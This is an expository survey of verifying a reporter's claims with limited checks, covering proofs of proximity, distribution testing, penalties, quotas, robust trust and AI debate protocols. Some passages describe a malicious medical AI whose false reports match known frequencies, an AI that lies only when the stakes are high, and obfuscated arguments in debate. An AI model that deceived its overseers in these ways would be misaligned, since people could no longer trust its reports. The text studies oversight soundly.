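In sum-check, the client has to see all the data once. Like the written kind mentioned earlier, an interactive *proof of proximity* lets the overseer read only a few places in the data and shows only that the claim is close to true, but the overseer can also question the reporter. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) states two requirements. If the claim is true, an honest reporter can get it accepted with high probability. If more than a share *ε* of the entries would have to change to make it true, the overseer rejects it with high probability, whatever the reporter does.

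The gap between these two cases is unavoidable because a few spot checks will usually miss a single wrong entry. For any nontrivial claim, the overseer must check on the order of 1/*ε* places.

Some claims become worthless if the overseer accepts "close to true". Any ledger can be given an even number of yes entries by changing at most one entry, so every ledger is close to satisfying the claim that this number is even. A claim that the ledger is in date order remains useful, because a ledger that is close to date order must have most of its entries in order.

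A typical proof of proximity starts like sum-check, with an exchange that reduces the original claim to claims about the value of the data's polynomial at random points. A streaming client would compare these with a stored value. An overseer with no stored value asks further questions that break the claims into smaller ones about parts of the data, until it can test them by reading a few entries.

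Such proofs exist for every problem that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly, including basic arithmetic and many questions about networks. If the overseer looks at *τ* entries, the conversation takes about *n/τ* bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million entries, the overseer could look at 1,000 and exchange roughly 1,000 bits. The number of entries read times the number of bits exchanged is again about *n*, but here many rounds don't help. Under a strong but plausible cryptographic assumption, no method can do much better for all such problems.

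Aaronson and colleagues extended these proofs to entries of unequal importance. For instance, a client might care about errors in proportion to the value of each invoice. The client doesn't need to know these weights if it can draw invoices at random according to them. For *τ* up to √*n* and *ε* at least 1/*τ*, the proofs need about the same resources as when every entry counts equally. As with ordinary spot checks, the reporter must not find out which entries the overseer has looked at.

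### Claims about a population

Sometimes the overseer can't even choose where to look. Suppose a company sells a dataset of visits to a million shops, and a buyer wants to know how the visits are spread. The truth is now a *distribution*, which gives a probability to each of *k* possible outcomes (here, the shops). The seller knows the whole distribution, while the buyer's trusted signal is a few random visits that it has observed directly. The number of these samples measures the buyer's bandwidth.

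The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1, and two distributions are close if it is small.

Help from the seller can greatly reduce the number of samples the buyer needs. Suppose the seller claims that at most half of the shops ever receive visits. Without help, the buyer would need on the order of *k*/log *k* samples to test this. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) describes a method that needs far fewer. The seller lists the 500,000 shops that supposedly receive all the visits, and the buyer checks that each sample comes from a shop on the list. If any list of that size must miss at least 10 per cent of visits, 30 samples will expose the lie 96 per cent of the time.

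This method uses fewer samples but needs a very long message, about ten million bits for a list of 500,000 shops. Chiesa and Gur proved that when the reporter sends one message and the overseer doesn't reply, the message length in bits times the number of samples must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without help. This is because the overseer could do without the reporter by trying every possible message on the same set of samples. There are 2^*b* possible messages of *b* bits, and taking about *b* times as many samples makes errors rare enough to try them all.

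Exchanging messages with the reporter can reduce the number of samples needed. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) summarises known results on estimating the number of outcomes that occur, the distance from an even spread, and *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. With *k* possible outcomes, each estimate takes about *k* samples without a reporter, but about √*k* are enough with a reporter and two messages. For a million shops, this reduces the number of samples from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

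#### Why confirming an even spread stays expensive

Suppose the seller claims that the distribution is *uniform*, so that every shop is equally likely. A buyer without help has to look for repeats, which are twice as common if only half of the shops receive visits. But with 100 samples from a million shops, the chance of seeing any repeat is only about 0.5 per cent if the distribution is uniform and 1 per cent if half of the shops receive no visits. The buyer needs on the order of √*k* samples, or a few thousand, to tell the two cases apart.

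The seller can't reduce this number, however much it explains. Chiesa and Gur prove this by supposing that some conversation could convince the buyer with fewer samples. The honest seller only has to handle the uniform distribution, which the buyer knows just as well. So the buyer can play both parts, using its real samples for its own side. If the true distribution is uniform, the buyer will accept, just as it would with an honest seller. If the true distribution is far from uniform, the imitated seller is making a false claim, and the method has to reject any such seller with high probability. The buyer could therefore test uniformity on its own with fewer than √*k* samples, which is impossible.

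Chiesa and Gur stated this argument for a single message. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, note that it also covers conversations of any length, even with several reporters who all know the same distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses the same idea to build a test from a verification method, with an imitation reporter that knows only the reference distribution.

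Apart from saving the overseer memory, a reporter can help only by narrowing down which of many possible truths is the actual one. A claim that names a single known distribution leaves nothing to narrow down, but the reporter can still save memory. An overseer with very little memory would need almost *k* samples to test uniformity alone, because it can't remember earlier outcomes well enough to spot repeats. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) uses sum-check-style methods for streaming data to bring this back down to about √*k*, with memory only polylogarithmic in *k*.

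#### Hiding a real sample among decoys

The reporter can help much more if the overseer's questions depend on hidden samples. Chiesa and Gur's example applies to a theatre that claims never to sell two neighbouring seats. An inspector notes the numbers of a few occupied seats at random and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to add one to its number. The inspector then gives the theatre the resulting numbers and asks for the originals. If the claim is true, the theatre can always answer, because only one of the two possible seats can be occupied. If many neighbouring seats are occupied, it often has to guess. The inspector needs only a constant number of samples, but would need about the square root of the number of seats without the theatre's help.

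When the claim is about a distribution, the overseer has to keep its coin tosses hidden. Chiesa and Gur proved that if the overseer's messages are only public coin tosses, the length of the conversation times the number of samples is again at least on the order of the number of samples needed without help. In most interactive proofs, by contrast, the overseer can make all its random choices public with little overhead.

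Canonne and colleagues used hidden coins to confirm that a distribution is *not* uniform. Their basic protocol has one round:

1. The buyer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the buyer picks one of its real samples. If it lands tails, it makes up a decoy by choosing one of the *k* outcomes uniformly at random.
2. The buyer sends the seller this one outcome without saying where it came from.
3. The seller guesses whether the outcome is real or a decoy.
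4. The buyer accepts if the guess is right.

If the true distribution is uniform, real samples and decoys look exactly the same, so nobody can guess right more than half the time. If the true distribution is at distance *ε* from uniform, an honest seller can say "real" whenever the outcome is more likely than 1 in *k* and will be right with probability (1 + *ε*)/2, which is the best any strategy can do.

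Suppose half of the shops share all the visits equally, so that the distance is 1/2. The seller recognises every real sample, because real samples always come from visited shops. The seller mistakes half of the decoys for real samples, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. If the buyer plays 50 rounds and accepts when at least 32 guesses are right, the chances of rejecting an honest seller and of accepting one whose data are really uniform are each about 3 per cent.

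These 50 rounds need at most 50 real samples, whether there are a million shops or a billion. Detecting a smaller distance from uniform takes more rounds, but the number still doesn't depend on *k*. Without help, an overseer would need on the order of *k*/log *k* samples to distinguish a distribution that is merely close to uniform from one that is far from it.

The protocol depends on the seller not knowing which samples the buyer holds. If the seller had supplied them, it could recognise them and guess correctly whatever the distribution. Passing is also weak evidence of a dataset's quality. A file that repeats a few junk records many times is very far from uniform, so its seller would pass easily.

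#### Other claims of difference

Canonne and colleagues extended the method to other claims that something differs from a standard. To test a claim that two characteristics are related, such as a visitor's age and choice of shop, the buyer needs decoys in which they are unrelated. It can make a decoy by pairing the age from one real visit with the shop from another. The seller then has to distinguish these decoys from real pairs.

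The buyer can also check a claim that the distribution is far from a whole family, such as all distributions whose probabilities steadily decrease from the first outcome to the last. The buyer first estimates the distribution from some samples, using a method that is accurate if the true distribution is in or near the family. If the estimate is far from the family, the buyer accepts the claim at once. Otherwise, the buyer uses the estimate to produce decoys. This takes few samples only if the buyer can learn distributions in the family from few samples. Confirming that a distribution *belongs* to such a family still takes about √*k* samples if the family includes the uniform distribution.

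Sending real samples to the seller may reveal private information about the people in them. Du and colleagues studied protocols that limit how much anyone can learn about a single sample. They found that in one-round protocols, hidden coins give no real advantage over public ones when the limits are very strict, but can when the limits are looser.

A stronger trusted signal also changes how many samples the overseer needs. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) considers an overseer that can request a random sample from any group of outcomes it chooses, such as a random visit to one of ten named shops. With a reporter's help, the number of samples this overseer needs is only polylogarithmic in *k*.

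#### A claim and its denial can have different prices

An overseer working alone can use the same test to decide whether a distribution is uniform or far from uniform, since ruling out one establishes the other. With a reporter, the two claims need separate protocols, because each protocol has to convince the overseer when the claim is true and resist deception when it is false. A reporter can prove that the distribution is far from uniform by telling real samples from decoys, which would be impossible if the distribution were uniform. The same method can't prove that the distribution is uniform, because the reporter could only offer its failure to tell the samples apart, which it could fake by guessing.

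The same is true of the number of shops that receive visits. A seller can support an upper limit by listing the shops, because a visit to any other shop would prove the list wrong. A list can't show that *at least* 500,000 shops receive visits, because 30 samples wouldn't show whether the shops they missed have any visitors.

An overseer that can choose which claim to ask for should therefore choose one that an honest reporter can demonstrate. For example, suppose a lottery machine draws six numbers from 49, which gives nearly 14 million possible results, and a regulator can run test draws in private. A critic who knows that the machine can produce only half of the results could prove this with about 50 test draws. An operator who says that the machine is fair would need the regulator to run on the order of 3,700 draws, even if the operator published every detail of how the machine works.

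## Reporters who weigh the gain from lying against the risk of a check

The guarantees for fingerprints, spot checks and sum-check hold even against a reporter who will try any strategy, regardless of the consequences. Most reporters do care, so an overseer who knows what they stand to gain and lose can constrain them more with the same few checks.

Suppose a lie earns the reporter *g* if the overseer misses it and costs the reporter *L* if the overseer detects it, both compared with telling the truth. If the overseer detects the lie with probability *p*, lying is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. This is zero or less when

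*p ≥ g/(g + L)*

An agency that could gain $100,000 by lying but would lose $900,000 if caught has no reason to lie once the chance of detection reaches 10 per cent.

### How a penalty strengthens a spot check

Twenty telephone calls will almost never find a single false entry in a ledger of a million, but they may still deter one. Suppose the agency earns $2 for each unpaid invoice it marks as paid, but must pay $100,000 if any call exposes a false entry. One false entry has a 1 in 50,000 chance of costing $100,000, so the expected penalty is $2, which cancels the gain. With 10,000 false entries, the agency would keep $20,000 if it escaped, but the calls would expose it 18 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is about $16,400 and its expected penalty about $18,200. No other number of false entries yields an expected profit either.

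In this example, the penalty multiplied by the number of calls must be at least $2 million. If the agency has only $10,000 to lose, the client needs to make 200 calls. If it has nothing to lose, only certain detection will deter it.

The condition is also hard to meet when the reporter needs to succeed only once. If the agency's owner could steal $10 million and disappear, and the client could recover at most $100,000 from a failed attempt, the client would need at least a 99 per cent chance of detecting the theft in time.

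A large penalty also falls on honest mistakes. If a careful agency gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, 20 calls will find a mistake about 2 per cent of the time, which costs the agency $2,000 a year on average. It will probably want a higher fee to cover this. The client also has to keep making the calls, even though they find nothing year after year if the threat works. A client who quietly stops gives the agency a reason to start lying.

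### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested back-checks in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the customer. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

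The experiment covered 473 plants in two cities over two years. For 233 randomly chosen plants, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

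These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, so the false reports had probably allowed plants to pollute more than they needed to.

In terms of the deterrence condition, random assignment and central payment reduced *g*, because auditors no longer won business by pleasing the plant. Back-checks raised *p*, and accuracy pay raised *L*. The experiment made these changes together, so we can't tell from it how well back-checks would work for auditors whom the plants still chose and paid.

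### One check and no penalties

An employer can refuse to hire a candidate who lies in an interview, but usually can't punish the candidate further. An unqualified candidate who wouldn't get the job by telling the truth therefore has nothing to lose by lying. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how well a listener can do in this position. In their model, a speaker knows two facts and always wants the listener to say yes. The listener should say yes only for some combinations of the facts, and can check only one of the two facts.

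Suppose a candidate's performance in each of two previous jobs deserves a score from 1 to 5, with all 25 combinations equally likely. The employer wants to hire anyone whose total is at least 7, but has time to question only one former employer, who will reveal the true score for that job.

Suppose a deserving candidate has scores of 4 and 4, and two undeserving ones have 4 and 2, and 2 and 4. Both undeserving candidates can say what the deserving one says. If the employer then checks the first job, the candidate with 4 and 2 looks the same as the deserving one, and if it checks the second, the candidate with 2 and 4 does. So the employer must either turn away the deserving candidate or risk hiring one of the others. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake for three such candidates add up to at least 1. They call this the *L-principle*, because the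 three combinations form an L on a grid.

The 25 combinations contain five such groups that don't overlap:

| Deserving candidate | Undeserving, same first score | Undeserving, same second score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| 5 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

Any rule makes at least one mistake in each group, so it must be wrong for at least five of the 25 combinations, or 20 per cent. A simple rule achieves this minimum. The employer asks the candidate to name a job with a score of 5, checks that job, and hires the candidate if its score is 5. This rule wrongly rejects (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), and wrongly accepts (1, 5) and (5, 1).

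An employer who ignored what candidates said would make the wrong decision at least 24 per cent of the time. The employer could achieve that rate by checking one job and hiring anyone who scored 4 or 5 there. If the employer instead asked for both scores, checked one at random and hired everyone whose claim about that score was true, the error rate would be 28 per cent, because every undeserving candidate except the one with 1 and 1 could lie about a single score and pass half the time.

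For more complicated cases, the L-principle turns the search for the best rule into a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem that computers solve easily. Its unknowns are the probabilities of a mistake for each combination of facts. The programme minimises their average, weighted by how common each combination is, while requiring the three probabilities in every L to add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the listener can always achieve the solution with at most one toss of a fair coin.

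Choosing at random which fact to check matters when one fact alone is little help in making the right decision. Suppose a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. If each witness has three equally likely stories, checking a random witness leads to the wrong decision one time in six, compared with two times in nine under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

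With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share *δ* of requests deserve a yes, rejecting every request is wrong with probability *δ*, and checking a random fact is wrong with probability at most (1 − *δ*)/2. The smaller of these probabilities can't exceed one third. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the listener doesn't need to commit to the rule, because the speaker has a best response that leaves the listener with no reason to depart from the rule.

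### Letting the reporter steer the check

In the hiring example, the candidate's claim is useful mainly because it tells the employer what to check. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, studied this effect in a model where a seller's product has *N* attributes, each good or bad. The buyer knows the price, hears the seller's message, checks one attribute, and decides whether to buy. The seller wants a sale whatever the quality. If the buyer couldn't check anything, the message would have no effect, because every seller would send whichever message sold best.

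When the buyer can check one attribute, the seller can name the *k* best attributes without saying how good they are. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. Ball and Gao call this a *top-k equilibrium* if neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Whether this equilibrium exists depends on the price.

In one of their examples, a product has four attributes and is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four good ones. If each good attribute is worth $100 to the buyer, their formulas give these results:

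| What the seller names | Prices at which this is an equilibrium | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| The best attribute | $0 to $167 | 80% |
| The best two | $33 to $200 | 70% |
| The best three | $67 to $233 | 60% |
| Nothing, and the buyer checks at random | $100 to $300 | 50% |

A seller who names only the best attribute will pass the check unless all four are bad, so passing is weak evidence of quality. Above $167, the buyer would do better to check something the seller hadn't named. At higher prices, the seller has to name more attributes and accept a greater risk of failing. Talking helps the seller at prices above $100 and up to $233. At $100 or less, the buyer would buy anyway.

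Ball and Gao also derive a limit that applies to every equilibrium, whatever the price. A product with *j* − 1 good attributes must sell at least (*j* − 1)/*j* times as often as one with *j*. Its seller can send the same message as the better product's seller, and the buyer will notice only by checking the one attribute that differs. With one check, the buyer can therefore tell very bad products from good ones fairly well, but can hardly tell a product with 99 good attributes from one with 100.

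#### Who should choose what to check

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) compared checks chosen by the reporter with checks chosen by the overseer. They had 192 people at the University of Nottingham play 30 rounds of a card game, half as senders and half as receivers. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The receiver saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Receivers earned a point for accepting a hand that totaled at least 11 or rejecting a hand that totaled less.

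In theory, the receiver's best result is the same whoever picks the card. Against a perfectly strategic sender, the receiver can do no better in either version than to accept exactly those hands with a card of 7 or more. This gives the right decision about 81 per cent of the time.

Senders reported fewer than 20 per cent of their bad hands truthfully. Most senders with one high card told the truth about it and exaggerated the other. Senders showed their higher card 96 per cent of the time when they could choose which to show, but receivers checked the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time when the choice was theirs.

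Receivers made the right decision in 77 per cent of rounds when the sender chose and 78 per cent when the receiver chose. The difference is not significant, but the mistakes differed. Receivers accepted bad hands with a high card 68 per cent of the time when the sender chose and 44 per cent when the receiver chose. They accepted bad hands without a high card 14 per cent of the time when the sender chose and 23 per cent when the receiver chose.

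Receivers who chose which card to check could have been right 85 per cent of the time by following a fixed rule. Under this rule, they would check the higher claim and accept only if the sender claimed a good hand, the checked claim was true and the card was at least 7. This is better than the theoretical 81 per cent because some senders admitted to bad hands. Overseers may therefore gain more from following a fixed rule than from choosing what to check, although the players risked only 50 pence a round and a professional liar might behave differently.

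### Quotas over many decisions

An overseer who can't check any single claim may still know how often each answer should occur. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that this knowledge can be enough to make honesty worthwhile.

In one of their examples, two people have to choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person prefers one option, either weakly (worth 1 point to them) or strongly (worth 2). The four possible preferences are equally likely, and the aim is to pick the option with more points in total. If they make only one such decision, both will claim a strong preference. If they make 100, a rule can require each person to claim each of the four preferences exactly 25 times. Anyone who exaggerates a weak preference must then understate a strong one elsewhere, and so gives up influence where it is worth more to them.

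The quota forces even honest people to misreport a little, because their true preferences won't fall into four groups of exactly 25. In this example, they would misstate about 7 of 100 answers on average, but only about 70 of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later had to loosen the paper's separate bound on how truthful the reports are, but confirmed that the share of lies still vanishes as *K* grows.

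#### Lies that a quota does not stop

A quota can't stop a reporter from swapping two answers, so it works only if the reporter gains nothing by swapping. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result requires an *efficient* decision rule, meaning that no other rule would make anyone, including the reporters, better off without making someone else worse off. If the overseer's aims conflict with the reporter's, the reporter may still gain from some swaps. For instance, the bank's total acts as a quota on the agency's ledger, but the agency can still shield a friend.

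*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives a mandatory grading curve as an everyday example of a quota. A teacher who may give top grades to only 20 per cent of the class can't inflate everybody's marks, but can still give those grades to favourites. Ball and Kattwinkel derived a limit on how many decisions a quota can get wrong, and proved that no method without payments offers a better guarantee. They also measured the harm done when the overseer has the frequencies wrong. For example, if 30 per cent of the class deserve top grades, a limit of 20 per cent forces even an honest teacher to mark down a tenth of the class.

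An overseer can also put the quota on its own decisions, for example by approving exactly 30 per cent of projects whatever evidence the applicants produce. According to *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), such rules remain optimal when the overseer knows neither the applicants' preferences nor what kinds of evidence they could generate. The applicants in that setting still pursue some aim of their own, however, and an adviser that only wants to do harm can exploit a known quota.

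In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) illustrate this with a medical AI. Doctors know that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. They ask the AI how this need relates to a trait that 40 per cent of patients have. Suppose the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment. A malicious AI can report that none of them need it, but that two thirds of the other 60 per cent do. That is 40 per cent of all patients, so the report matches the known frequency. The doctors then treat everyone without the trait, none of whom need treatment.

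Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the only trait the AI can use singles out 1 per cent of all patients, a malicious AI can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The same limit means an honest AI can help at most 1 per cent of patients.

### When the reporter's motives are unknown

Often the overseer doesn't know whether the reporter wants to help or to harm. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability *α* and otherwise sends whatever message does the most damage. The overseer can't verify the message but may have private information. It wants the rule with the best average result against such an adviser.

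Dworczak and Smolin proved that every optimal rule works like a *trust region*, a set of reports that the overseer takes at face value. If the adviser's report falls inside the region, the overseer combines it with its own information in the usual way. If it falls outside, the overseer replaces it with the closest belief in the region, meaning the one the overseer would lose least by acting on if the report were true.

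When the question is whether a statement is true, the trust region is a range of probabilities around what the overseer believed beforehand. Suppose it started at 50 per cent, an honest adviser's reports would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the overseer's loss is the square of its error. For *α* above one half, the region then covers a fraction

*(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²))/α*

of the full range, centred on 50 per cent.

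| Probability that the adviser is truthful | Reports taken at face value | How the overseer treats a report of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | none | as 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | as 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | as 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | as 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | as 92% |

The overseer distrusts extreme reports because honest advisers rarely make them, but liars would make them constantly if such reports worked. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that doctors could treat an AI's near-certain diagnosis as strong evidence and still order further tests before acting on it.

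The overseer uses all of its own information under the optimal rule. It should also keep that information from the adviser, because a liar who knew it could choose a more damaging message.

#### How much honesty makes advice worth having

If the question has two possible answers, the adviser is useless unless *α* is above one half. At exactly one half, a liar who always says the opposite of the truth cancels out the honest reports. With *N* possible answers, the threshold lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

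Suppose a detective has ten equally likely suspects and an adviser who knows the culprit. If *α* is 10 per cent, a liar who names each of the nine innocent suspects equally often makes the advice worthless, because every suspect is named 10 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If *α* is 20 per cent, the same liar names each innocent suspect less than 9 per cent of the time, so the named suspect is guilty with probability 20 per cent, up from 10 per cent without the advice. Favouring a few names wouldn't help the liar, because it would make the other names more believable. The advice is still wrong four times out of five, but it can help the detective decide whom to investigate first.

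Partial trust is usually no use to an overseer with only two possible actions and no information of its own. Suppose a bank can accept or reject each loan in a group where the good loans would earn $3 million in total and the bad ones would lose $1 million. It earns $2 million by accepting them all. If it follows an adviser who is truthful with probability *α* and otherwise recommends only the bad loans, it earns $3 million in the first case and loses $1 million in the second, for an average of (4*α* − 1) million dollars. The bank should therefore follow all of the advice if *α* is above 75 per cent and ignore it otherwise.

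#### If the probability of honesty is only a guess

These rules require the overseer to know *α*, and a wrong figure can make the advice harmful. In the true-or-false example, an overseer who believes *α* is 90 per cent will trust reports between 24 and 76 per cent. If the true figure is below about 73 per cent, a liar can make this overseer do worse than one who ignores the adviser.

An overseer loses less by underestimating *α*, how often the adviser is truthful, than by overestimating it. One who assumes 75 per cent when the truth is 90 per cent still gets about four fifths of the available benefit. An overseer who knows only that *α* is at least 75 per cent can safely use that figure, because any fixed trust region works better the more often the adviser is truthful.

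Even a lower limit on *α* is hard to justify. A company might estimate *α* for a large pool of human advisers from the share it has caught lying. But copies of one AI model are likely to share faults, which may come from training rather than from weighing gains, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent cases. A long record of accurate reports doesn't justify a limit either, because an adviser that lies only when the stakes are high would have the same record until the first high-stakes case.

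Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues to test an AI repeatedly without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks and the overseer can run enough tests, a misaligned AI must either behave well throughout or eventually reveal itself. This restores deterrence, since any task might be the one the overseer checks. The method requires that the AI can't tell a test from real work and that the overseer already knows the right answers to the tests.

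## Two opposed reporters and a judge who sees only short extracts

A reporter who can influence which few parts of a report the judge checks will direct the judge to the parts that look best. A second reporter who knows the same facts and gains by exposing the first will point out the errors.

In the ledger of running totals, random checks would almost certainly miss the one row in a million where the agency added $50,000 too much. But suppose a rival agency wants the contract and has its own copy of the payment records. The rival can name the row, and the client can check it with one telephone call. The client doesn't have to trust the rival, because a false accusation would fail the same check.

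### Halving the dispute

The client doesn't even need to receive the million rows. In a method called *bisection*, the two agencies start from different totals and narrow their disagreement down to one payment:

1. The agency states the running total at the midpoint of the disputed payments.
2. The rival accepts or rejects this figure. If it accepts, they continue with the second half of the payments. If it rejects, they continue with the first half.
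3. They repeat this until one payment remains, and the client asks that customer about it.

The two sides always agree on the running total at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about it at the end, so one of them must be wrong about some payment in between. Suppose eight customers paid 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, which adds up to 31, but the agency claims 36.

| Disputed payments | Midpoint | Agency's running total there | True running total | Rival's response |
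|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | after payment 4 | 9 | 9 | accepts |
| 5 to 8 | after payment 6 | 28 | 23 | rejects |
| 5 and 6 | after payment 5 | 14 | 14 | accepts |

Only payment 6 is left. The agency's figures imply that it was 28 − 14 = 14, but the customer says it was 9, so the agency loses. If the rival had lied by rejecting a correct figure, the dispute would have ended at a payment that the agency had right.

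Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a million payments take 20 rounds and a billion take 30. The method also works for any other long computation. The two sides compare the contents of the computer's memory instead of a running total, and the judge then repeats a single step of the computation.

If one side writes out every step in advance, the other can point to the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge then has to read. Their computation consists of *gates*, simple operations that each combine two bits into one. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the challenger disputes and three more for its two inputs and its output. These 23 bits are enough because an opponent chooses them after the other side has committed to its answer, whereas a fixed 20-bit signal barely narrows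 down a ledger of a million entries. If the answer depends on every entry in the ledger, the judge must read at least 20 bits in any debate.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest of this kind for overseeing AI. Two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the models by having them play against each other, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

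If both models play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one model's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

One example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. For a 100-digit number, bisection takes about 332 rounds, and the judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether one number is prime. But an honest debater would have to know the exact count at every midpoint, which no real computer could work out. The 2018 result therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as does the 23-bit result.

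*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest debater, who wins against a liar with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than running the computation once. One debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Some of these steps can be human judgements. Methods for questioning a single reporter, such as sum-check, need a precise mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

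The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can still be large. If a small shift in people's judgements would shift the conclusion by the same amount, the method allows an error of only one in 600, and the published formula requires millions of ratings. Alice must also write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

### When neither side can find the flaw

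Bisection fails if Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't tell where. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with one of Barnes's examples. Alice claims that a certain number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

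Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number, which no publicly known method can do if the number has, say, 600 digits. If he has to guess in each of 20 rounds which half contains the only factor, he has about a one in a million chance of reaching it, which is no better than a single random check.

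#### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. Alice earns more the further Bob's estimates are off in the direction she named.

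Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, only one of which contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too high. If she divides that range into ten again, his estimate for the next range she picks will probably be only one point too high. Her obfuscated argument therefore gains her very little.

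Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this against every strategy she might use. The extra amount is manageable only if Alice splits each claim into no more than a few parts. The proven limit includes a factor of 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten.

An honest Alice can also lose, because Bob can defeat a delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The method therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion depends on the majority, *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion needs every one of 1,000 parts to be true, *ρ* is 1,000. The method also rejects some true claims because Alice could not find a stable argument for them.

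The guarantee against a lying Alice holds on average over many questions, so she could still win on some of them. The first version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026.

#### Back to a random check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses at once, or picks a part at random for further debate.

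For example, suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when most do not. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random one of the papers she says support her, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she misreported. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper could change the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The method treats such an argument as too sensitive.

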